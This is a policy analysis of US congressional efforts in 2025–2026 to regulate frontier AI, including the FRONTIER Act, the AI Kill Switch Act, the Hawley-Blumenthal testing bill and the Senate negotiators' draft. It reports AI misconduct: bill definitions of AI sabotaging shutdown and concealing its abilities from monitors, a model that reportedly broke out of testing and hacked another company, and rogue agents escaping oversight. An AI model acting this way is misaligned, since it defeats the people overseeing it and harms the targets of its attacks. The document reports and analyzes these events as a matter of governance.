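Because the defense act is passed every year, Congress can also build up rules gradually, as it has for autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2024 act required the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The 2025 act added annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, through 2029. The 2026 act added a notice for each waiver. Each of these small changes filled a gap in the one before, and the drafts for 2027 would set the content of the policy itself. Members could treat AI and CBRN weapons in the same way, first asking the steering committee about uplift and later requiring contractors to share their test results.

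Such a series would still depend on the Pentagon's contract with each company. Those relationships can break down, as happened with Anthropic in February 2026 in a dispute over the terms for military use of its models. The reporting system would not cover a company that lost or gave up its contracts, however capable its models were, or a developer that published an open-source model without ever selling to the military.

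## The frontier AI bills of 2025 and 2026

Between September 2025 and September 2026, members of both parties worked on four measures outside the defense acts that would regulate developers of the most advanced models, whether or not they had Pentagon contracts. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test the models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan want public safety plans and outside auditors. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want companies to be able to shut down their models when the government orders it. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have negotiated over a bill that might let officials block a model's release. None of the four had become law by early December 2026.

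| | Hawley-Blumenthal | Obernolte-Trahan | Lieu-Moran | Thune-Klobuchar-Cruz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of CBRN weapons | Not named; "weaponization" is one kind of adverse incident | Named in the definition of catastrophic risk | One factor in deciding which companies to cover | No public text in September; an aide gave nuclear and biological weapons as examples |
| Main duty | Take part in government tests | Publish safety plans, report incidents, hire auditors | Keep the ability to shut models down; report incidents | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe |
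| Enforcer | Energy Department runs the tests | Commerce Department, US attorney general, participating state attorneys general | Department of Homeland Security | Commerce Department, with challenges in federal court |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | Unknown |
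| State AI laws | No override | Overrides some rules for frontier developers | No override | Overrides laws on certain risks |
| Latest known stage | Senate Commerce Committee | House committees | Introduced in the House | Still under negotiation in mid-September |

### Tests at the Energy Department

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a Senate bill, would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a classified testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and supply whatever the department needed, which could include a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns during training). Nobody could release such a model without complying.

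The program would collect data on how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, "scheming behavior", threats to critical infrastructure, and a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition or healthy labor markets. Only one item concerns weapons, "a risk of weaponization" by a designated foreign adversary or terrorist group, or by any other adversary of the US government. The bill does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

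That wording fits a hostile state that turns a model into a weapon better than it fits a beginner who asks a chatbot for help with a virus. A lone attacker who has no quarrel with the government might not count as its "adversary", though officials could read the word loosely. The department would probably test models for weapons risks anyway. Its laboratories design nuclear weapons and employ biologists, and at a Senate hearing in 2023, Rick Stevens and David Turk had offered their help with testing AI models.

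The bill has far more detail on loss of control, which it defines in seven ways. One is that a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, this would include a chatbot that answers in English after its operator told it to use French. The definition would cause little harm in a program that only collects data, but Congress would need a narrower one before penalizing anyone under it.

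The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require companies to take part in the tests, but a developer that cooperated could release its model even if the results were alarming. The Romney bill would have let officials prohibit the release. Hawley and Blumenthal put off the decision about whether to grant that power. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. The program would also develop options for managing superintelligence, and the bill mentions nationalization as one possibility. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

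### From a 269-page draft to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in early June 2026. Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* described a 269-page text that also covered AI education, job losses, research and fraud. On July 23, the two representatives introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

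The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of these things:

- giving "assistance that is not publicly available" toward a "chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or cyber weapon"
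- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or a user

The June version, the U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), listed only CBRN weapons in the first item, and the drafters added cyber weapons in July. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law on frontier developers, uses nearly the same definition, including the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The most explicit CBRN language in these four measures therefore probably came from a state law that the bill is meant to displace.

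The weapons clause contains a rough test for uplift. The July text excludes information that people can already find "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". A company would not be responsible for a chatbot that repeated a textbook, but it could not excuse its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gave the same answer. The Romney bill would have left only models above the compute threshold out of its baseline, while the July text leaves out any general-purpose model.

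But a person could gain ability from information that is already public. In 2024 the Romney group worried about a single tool that gathers scattered knowledge and explains it to a non-expert. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could argue that every fact in the explanation had already been published. That argument would be harder to make about advice on why a particular experiment had failed, because nobody would have published that answer.

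The bill also sets a standard for acceptable risk, which the Romney bill did not. A model's anticipated benefits must "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of both. If an assessor expects a model to save 2,000 lives through faster drug development, but sees a one-in-1,000 chance that it will help cause a pandemic that kills a million people, the expected loss is 1,000 lives and the model passes. If the chance is one in 400, the expected loss is 2,500 lives and the model fails. No existing test can distinguish between those two probabilities, so the result would depend on the assessor's judgment.

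#### Who would have to do what

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes duties that increase with a company's size. Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on its capabilities and risks by the time of release, and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year.

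The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would have to retain an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. The organization would decide whether the company's precautions met the standard of benefits outweighing risks, and it could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary.

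The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or use inside the company. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Willful violations would be crimes. The power to issue these orders is the strongest in the bill, and it covers the danger that an attacker will soon use a model to make a biological weapon. Unless the secretary issued an order, a company could release a model without anyone's permission.

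The bill would exclude specialized biological models even more completely than Romney's would have. It requires a frontier model to have broad training data and a general purpose, so a model trained only on genetic sequences would not count however much computing power it used. Commerce could raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation but could not lower it as training became more efficient. The June draft would also have had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation study safeguards against the use of AI to develop CBRN threats, but the FRONTIER Act does not include that task.

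The bill, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and at least one other. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, was pushing for a September markup and new language on containing AI systems, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill as pending before Energy and Commerce.

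### The power to order a shutdown

Lieu said in 2024 that stopping a model from helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon could get "very complicated". The bill he and Moran introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act mainly addresses a different danger.

The U.S. House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would cover a company that earned at least $500 million the previous year from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. The company would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system, cut off its users or shut it down. It would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days. Such an incident occurs outside testing and is one of these:

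- "sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down" the system
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring or shutdown mechanisms
- loss of control, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

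The bill also mentions CBRN in its rules on which companies and systems it covers. The Department of Homeland Security would update these rules every year, and would have to consider the need to include companies whose work could advance AI in national security, including its cyber and CBRN capabilities. A company could therefore come under the law because its models could provide detailed information about pathogens, but the law would require it to prepare for a shutdown, not to test or limit that capability.

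The department could order a shutdown only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Officials could act before anyone got hurt if a model deceived its monitors, but if a terrorist used an obedient model to design a virus, they might have to wait for ten deaths and then argue that the developer had not intended its model to give such help. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) describes the power more broadly, as covering any AI system that can cause catastrophic harm. The company would at least need the technical means to suspend a user who was breaking the law. These measures would not help much if the attacker had already downloaded an open-source model.

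### The Senate negotiators' draft

The fourth measure might be the strongest, but the public knows it only through news reports. On September 11, Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were discussing a "duty of care" for developers of the most capable models. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The government could block the release of models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court.

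A second report, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), added that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable. The law's strictness would depend largely on that definition, because a duty of care leaves officials, and then judges, to decide afterward whether a company did enough, rather than listing the tests it must run.

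No definition of "catastrophic risks" was available either. Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on September 14 that the negotiators had not published a text. The senators' public statements indicated roughly which risks they meant. Cruz wrote that the bill would "address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats." Klobuchar referred more generally to "the greatest risks posed by AI models" and wanted developers to work with government experts on testing. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, wanted the national laboratories to test whether models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help people develop biological or nuclear weapons.

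Aides told Roll Call that the draft built on the bill Thune and Klobuchar had moved through committee in 2024. That bill regulated AI used in decisions about jobs, credit and criminal justice, and did little about weapons. If the reports are right, they added weapons risk to their legislation only in this Congress, along with a power to stop releases that they had earlier avoided.

### From a forecast to incidents

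Dario Amodei's July 2023 warning to Blumenthal's subcommittee about biological weapons was a forecast of what models might do in two or three years. By September 2026, Blumenthal could point to things AI systems had already done. He and Hawley wrote to congressional leaders that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about such agents' ability to "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure". They added that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", Solender reported.

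In July, OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that a model had broken out of its testing environment and hacked another AI company. The target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets.

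Lieu used the incident to promote his bill. In August he told CNBC that Congress had to pass it that year because advanced models were "already doing" unauthorized hacks of other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). But the published draft is dated July 13, ten days before he introduced the bill, so he had probably settled most of the text before the incident was disclosed.

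Warnings from AI company staff added to the pressure in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he had resigned partly because "people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. AI-related stocks fell around the world on September 14 after leaders of some of the largest companies called for slower development.

Advocacy groups shifted their emphasis in the same way. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had supported both the Romney bill and the DNA-screening bill because of weapons risks. On September 16, ARI and 19 other organizations wrote to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They cited multi-agent incidents, whistleblowers and models "escaping human oversight", and asked for binding standards and independent audits. The letter does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

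Supporters of legislation can argue more easily from an incident than from a forecast. They can cite a break-in that the company itself disclosed, without having to show how much help a chatbot gives a beginner, which the laboratory trial of 2025 had not settled in their favor. But the incidents are weak evidence about pandemics, and they do not by themselves show that a model could escape control permanently.

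They are also a reason to regulate models before release. The OpenAI model was in testing, so a review like the one in the Romney bill, which began when a developer was ready to release a model, might have come too late. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would reach models in development and internal use. S. 2938 would subject a company to testing once it took steps to begin training, although the bill's prohibition applies only to release.

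#### Did the weapons language stay in the bills?

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors kept CBRN weapons in its legal definitions but stopped talking about them, though this was not true of all the bills. The text names all four kinds of weapons, but when Trahan released the draft in June, she spoke of threats to "our national security, our safety, and our workforce", and Obernolte referred to "emerging risks". By August, Subramanyam wanted to add language on containment.

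Hawley and Blumenthal left CBRN weapons out of their bill in September 2025, ten months before OpenAI's disclosure. The bill was mainly about loss of control, so the 2026 letter brought their public case closer to it. Lieu and Moran mention the weapons, but not in the part that determines when the government may act.

Biological and nuclear weapons remained prominent in public statements during the Senate talks, even in the week when most of the news was about rogue agents. Cruz, who had accused AI companies of "absurd exaggeration" two years earlier, described the bill in terms of those weapons. Concerns about cyber risk and loss of control had therefore added to the weapons argument more than they had replaced it, and sponsors differed in how much weight they gave each.

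### The dispute over state laws

Companies and the Trump administration wanted federal law to override state AI rules, but Congress had twice refused. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from Trump's tax and spending bill. Republican leaders later tried to attach a similar measure to the fiscal 2026 defense act, but negotiators left it out after strong resistance from both parties, MeriTalk reported. Trump turned to an executive order, writing that there "must be only One Rulebook" for AI.

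Critics objected that those attempts would remove state protections without putting much in their place. The 2026 bills offered federal duties in return. OpenAI made a similar proposal in June, which Khan (2026) describes in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* as a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law.

Obernolte and Trahan first proposed to override, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Brad Carson, the president of ARI and a former Democratic congressman, called this a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state regulation into a ceiling. His group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little to justify overriding the states.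 The industry group NetChoice generally supported the effort but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime", one of the duties on companies that were meant to make up for overriding state laws.

The July bill has a narrower clause, which would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply their general laws. The Office of Rep. Trahan says the clause is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal duties, but a state could not respond to a new danger by writing stricter duties on those subjects. ARI and its allies still wanted Congress to set a minimum and let states go further.

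The Senate draft would block state laws on certain risks. One example an aide gave was a bad actor using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. A short list of risks would limit both federal power and the number of state laws the bill displaced, so senators who disliked regulation and senators who disliked preemption would both have a reason to prefer one. If the list covered only weapons, states could still regulate the risk of losing control of AI.

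Cantwell had given the negotiators feedback, but by mid-September she was not part of the talks. She opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. In early October she published her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Opposition from the House speaker and the president

Speaker Mike Johnson thought the industry's warnings about human extinction were overstated. He said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate", and argued that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium on AI development (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

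None of the four measures would impose a moratorium, so Johnson's point about China does not rebut the case for testing or audits, though those could also cause delay. Under self-regulation, a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not, even if both would prefer to slow down together. Johnson's best argument is probably that companies know their own models better than officials do, a concern that sympathetic senators raised in 2023 and 2024. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this concern by giving much of the assessment to licensed private organizations.

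President Trump went further and called the issue a "hoax". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. Rozen took these statements to mean that Trump would not sign a bill setting new rules for AI. Overriding a veto would require many Republicans to oppose the president.

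Thune's position was closer to Klobuchar's than to Trump's. He said Congress could put guardrails around the "more consequential threats" without hurting the country's position in the AI race, but he doubted that his own bill would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a solution to reach a vote. Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to design its rules first, and said Congress "could codify some of them" afterward. Several senators told Roll Call Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that week.

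To reach 60 votes, a Senate bill had to attract Democrats who wanted strict federal rules and no preemption while keeping Republicans who wanted the opposite, which made it hard to satisfy any one group. Time was also short, since after Rozen's first report the House had only one week of scheduled work before the November election and the Senate had three. Cruz had canceled a markup before the August recess to concentrate on child safety, and said in September that another depended on whether "we get bipartisan agreement".

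To get around the schedule, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection would block. The bill would require a kill switch that companies would control themselves. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Kennedy said a larger AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably afterward too.

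### Voluntary arrangements instead of a statute

The executive branch dealt with the companies directly. Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. On September 29 he and AI companies agreed to voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

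The accord and the FRONTIER Act both call for outside auditors. The act would add fines, rules on the auditors' independence and a public version of the report. Companies could not withdraw from the act's requirements. Before the accord, ARI and its allies had written that voluntary transparency commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow".

In June the Commerce Department went beyond voluntary measures and used export controls to block access temporarily to new Anthropic models. Congress had written those controls for other purposes, so the administration could stop a model without the evidence, deadlines and hearings that the FRONTIER Act would require. The act would extend the government's power over AI companies but also limit it, by making the act's emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

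Trahan wanted the Commerce Department to handle AI safety "out in the open" and not "inside the national security apparatus". Hawley was more comfortable with the administration's informal testing, which he called "good", but he wanted "a little more process around it" to make sure it continued.

### After the midterm elections

Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026. AI then became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. On November 19, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, asking for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation".

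In his letter (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026), he calls for outside evaluation of AI, rules to hold companies accountable, and measures against "national security challenges like cyber and biorisk". He also suggests considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human direction. The letter also covers jobs, energy bills, farmers' water and the concentration of wealth, and the word "biorisk" is its only reference to biological weapons.

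Hickenlooper proposed a Senate select committee on AI. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, had asked for a bipartisan one in September, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). Such a committee could build the expertise that senators had lacked since 2023, but it might also slow legislation if it had to share authority with the Commerce Committee. Hickenlooper wanted it to "complement" the existing committees, but he did not specify in his letter whether it could write bills.

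Van Hollen replied with a plan to bring bipartisan bills to the Senate floor, create a joint committee with the House and strengthen oversight by existing committees. He wanted leading AI companies to face mandatory independent evaluation and liability for the risks their products create. He cited recent cyber disruptions and concerns about AI hacking.

Elissa Slotkin also proposed a committee of both chambers, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946 (Newsweek, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026). That committee could send bills to the floor, unlike most joint committees. Slotkin compared AI with nuclear power as a dangerous new technology that the country had learned to limit. Her comparison is about how to govern a technology and does not depend on whether AI would help anyone build a bomb.

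In the House, Lieu had privately suggested a bipartisan select committee to Democratic leaders before the election. By December, Moran, Don Beyer and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, were starting an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A caucus can build support for bills but cannot mark them up. Thomas Massie, a departing Kentucky Republican, doubted that any of this would lead to regulation, because AI companies fund the politicians who would write the rules.

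The three introduced bills will die if Congress does not pass them by January 3, 2027. A Democratic majority in the next Congress could hold hearings and markups that Republican leaders had put off. But Hickenlooper expected his party to have at most 56 senators, four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate. Trump will still be president for the whole of that Congress, and overriding a veto would take 67 senators if all of them voted, so at least 11 Republicans would have to join the Democrats.

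## Why the weapons argument won support from both parties

Most of the bills that cited weapons risk had sponsors from both parties, but so did the main AI bills that did not mention weapons. The table lists nine weapons measures first and then six others.

| Measure | Main risk named | Leading sponsors | Who bears the duty | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markey-Budd study bills, 2023 and 2025 | AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons | Senate: 1 Democrat, 1 Republican | Health department | A reduced version left committee in a larger bill |
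| Nuclear launch funding ban, 2023 | AI launching nuclear weapons | House: 21 Democrats, 5 Republicans; Senate: 3 Democrats, 1 independent | US government | Introduced |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 defense act | AI weakening nuclear safeguards | Part of the defense act | Nobody; it states a policy | Law |
| Romney bill, 2024 | CBRN and cyber threats | 2 Democrats, 2 Republicans, 1 independent | AI developers | Referred to committee |
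| Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, 2025 | Terrorist propaganda and weapons | 3 Republicans, 1 Democrat | Homeland Security | Passed the House |
| Cotton-Klobuchar bill, 2026 | Dangerous synthetic DNA | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat | DNA suppliers | Introduced |
| Gillibrand bill, 2026 | Military AI, including weapons capabilities | 1 Democrat | Pentagon and its AI contractors | Introduced |
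| Nuclear launch ban, Senate's fiscal 2027 defense bill | AI launching nuclear weapons | 2 Democrats wrote the original bill | Pentagon | Left committee |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | CBRN, cyber and loss of control | 3 Republicans, 3 Democrats | AI developers | In House committees |
| Blumenthal-Hawley outline, 2023 | Privacy, deepfakes, elections, children | 1 Democrat, 1 Republican | AI developers | Draft outline |
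| Thune-Klobuchar bill, 2023 | AI in decisions about jobs, credit and justice | 4 Republicans, 4 Democrats | Companies that deploy or develop AI | Senate calendar |
| AI Safety Institute bill, 2024 | Weak standards; loss of the US lead | 3 Democrats, 3 Republicans, 1 independent | Federal agencies | Won committee approval |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | Intimate images shared without consent | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat | People who post them; online platforms | Law |
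| Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill, 2025 | Mainly loss of control | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat | AI developers | In Senate committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act, 2026 | Loss of control | 1 Democrat, 1 Republican | AI developers | Introduced |

All six of the other measures had leading sponsors from both parties, while the weapons group includes a bill that Kirsten Gillibrand introduced alone. Members of Congress evidently did not need a weapons argument to work together on AI. The argument may still have attracted some members who would otherwise have stayed away, or helped a measure get further.

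### Institutions that already handle weapons

A sponsor worried about weapons can usually find an agency and a committee that already deal with them. Edward Markey and Ted Budd assigned their study to the health official who plans for biological attacks, and both senators sat on the committee that oversees public health preparedness. Roll Call reported that Ted Lieu and Sara Jacobs, both California Democrats, turned to the defense bill that the House Armed Services Committee was already writing to address nuclear launch. The act that passed that year included Section 1638, and nobody had to create an office or persuade a new committee to take up nuclear weapons.

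The Romney bill also dealt with weapons, but its sponsors still had to propose a new office because the agencies with weapons expertise had not regulated software companies. The AI Safety Institute bill failed even though it relied on a standards agency that already housed the institute. Congress could easily give an existing department a task, but that did not settle who should supervise AI companies.

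### The influence of witnesses

Witnesses from AI companies and defense research may have influenced senators who distrusted activists. The Romney framework fits this explanation best because it closely follows the testimony that RAND's Jeff Alstott gave to a subcommittee on which Mitt Romney was the senior Republican.

But Markey and Lieu announced the nuclear launch bill in April 2023, before any of the hearings on biological weapons. Markey and Budd announced their study bills a week before Dario Amodei testified. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley heard Amodei's warning in person, but the outline they then wrote did not mention weapons.

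*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzes the six hearings on AI oversight that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. Leach classified 13 of the 21 witnesses as current or former technology industry workers, and found three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies advance the country's values by building it. Weapons risk is not one of the three. Leach was looking for ideas that serve the industry's interests and could have missed others, but the finding is consistent with the outline that Blumenthal and Hawley produced.

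Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue more broadly that AI companies and safety organizations have taken over decisions about acceptable risk by invoking an arms race and speculative existential dangers, and that the public should make those decisions democratically. Witnesses clearly influenced which dangers senators heard about, and critics had already objected that some of these experts shared a funder. It is harder to show that the witnesses won votes, since the senators who used their advice most directly wrote a bill that never reached a markup.

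### Disputes over bias and speech

Weapons risk also seems to avoid the parties' dispute over rules against biased AI. Many Republicans suspect that such rules would let officials impose their own politics, while many Democrats see them as basic civil rights protection. Both parties agree that terrorists should not be able to obtain a virus, and the Romney bill made use of that agreement by barring the proposed office from requiring tests for anything beyond CBRN and cyber risks.

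The Safety Institute bill suggests why such a limit could help. It concerned voluntary standards, but Ted Cruz still raised the dispute over bias. A sponsor cannot keep bias out of the debate just by not mentioning it, but a written ban on tests for bias at least addresses the suspicion in advance. The Romney bill never had a markup, so nobody knows whether its ban would have satisfied Cruz.

The Thune-Klobuchar bill is the best evidence against this explanation. It regulated AI in hiring, credit and criminal justice, where people most often argue about bias, yet it had four Republican sponsors and passed committee by voice vote. Focusing on weapons did not prevent party conflict either, since Democrats used the December 2025 House hearing on AI and biology to attack the administration's health policy.

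Voters are also less divided over bias than senators are. In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked 1,202 adults to judge arguments for and against testing AI systems that make important decisions about people (*Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Seventy-seven percent of Republicans and 79 percent of Democrats were convinced by the argument that biased AI can worsen inequality. Almost as many, 73 and 69 percent, were convinced by the counterargument that federal officials would build their own bias into the tests. After considering several more arguments, 84 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats favored the tests. Avoiding the subject of bias may therefore matter more for winning over certain senators than their voters.

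### Rivalry with China

Sponsors can combine a warning about weapons with a warning about foreign enemies. The Romney group did this by promising American dominance in its bill's title and requiring sellers of advanced chips to check foreign customers. A Republican who dislikes regulation may accept a rule meant to stop a hostile state from stealing or misusing American technology.

Opponents of regulation also cite China, probably more effectively. Cruz and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that slowing American companies would let China take the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that treating AI leadership as a matter of national security makes the case against meaningful regulation nearly irresistible, because it turns a choice among several reasonable policies into a question of national survival. Leach quotes Nvidia's William Dally telling senators to balance national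 security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". The China argument did little to protect the Safety Institute bill. Its supporters presented it as a way to win a global race, but Cruz still opposed it.

Polls suggest that foreign competition divides the parties more than safety does. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, but they differed more on competition with other countries. In a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

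Most Americans want both AI safety rules and a lead over other countries. Gallup found that 79 percent of Americans considered it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. It also found that 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security.

### Few companies covered, and little cost

If a law applies only above 10^26 training operations, most businesses can ignore it. This helped the Romney framework, since the medical imaging manufacturers endorsed it on the understanding that it would not cover their products. But the compute threshold limits the coverage, not the weapons argument. The Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill has the same threshold even though it is mainly about loss of control. The Cotton-Klobuchar bill would cover every company that sells synthetic DNA to Americans, and parts of that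 industry want it to pass.

Covering only a few companies can even make a bill harder to pass. If a rule costs five very large firms a lot, each can justify hiring lobbyists to fight it, which none would have much reason to do if the rule cost ten thousand firms a little each.

Cost to companies is the explanation that best fits which weapons measures advanced. Four measures at least made it out of committee: the reduced health study, the terrorism assessment and the two nuclear provisions in defense acts. All four apply only to the government. No committee has approved any of the four weapons bills that would impose duties on private companies.

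Lack of time may explain part of this pattern. The Romney bill was introduced only fifteen days before its Congress ended, and the other three date from 2026. Other bills in the table also weaken the rule. The Safety Institute bill placed no duties on companies and still failed, and the strategy bill that Markey and Budd reintroduced in 2025 has not advanced. A light burden probably removes one source of opposition without giving anyone a strong reason to spend scarce time on a bill.

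### A threat without an exceptional measure

International relations scholars use the word securitization for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that people will accept unusual measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, a speaker, usually someone with authority, claims that something people value, such as a nation, may not survive a threat. If the audience accepts the claim, the speaker can win support for steps that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or powers that bypass normal procedures. Until the audience accepts it, the claim is only a "securitizing move". The theory explains how an issue comes to be treated as a matter of security, whether or not the danger is real.

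In this case, Amodei and Alstott were early speakers, warning an audience of senators about a weapon that could cause a pandemic. Some of those senators, including Romney, then became speakers themselves. They took the warning to the rest of the Senate and asked for the power to keep a model off the market.

There is good evidence that Congress accepted the threat. Members of both parties at the 2025 House hearing agreed that AI might help someone make a biological weapon, and the House passed its terrorism assessment by voice vote. Accepting the threat required little of them, however. Congress has not decided whether to create a power to block models, since neither chamber has voted on one.

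For Buzan and his coauthors, a threat only has to resonate enough with its audience to make an emergency measure politically possible, even if the audience never adopts one. The Senate may have moved closer to that point in 2026, when even Cruz cited biological and nuclear threats as reasons for a bill that might let officials stop a release.

It is also unclear how exceptional the measure would be. The government already reviews new drugs before companies can sell them, and a law on AI models that went through committee and passed both chambers would be ordinary politics. The executive branch came closer to emergency action, since it didn't wait for Congress to accept a new threat. President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, and the Trump administration used export controls against Anthropic in 2026.

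Newsweek reported in December 2026 that Bernie Sanders had declared a national emergency over AI and urged colleagues to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. This is the most dramatic demand in Congress, though it is not specifically about weapons. A senator's declaration has no legal force, but it is a clear example of a securitizing move. Amodei said he would be open to a pause if it were verifiable and global, including China, which he thought unlikely.

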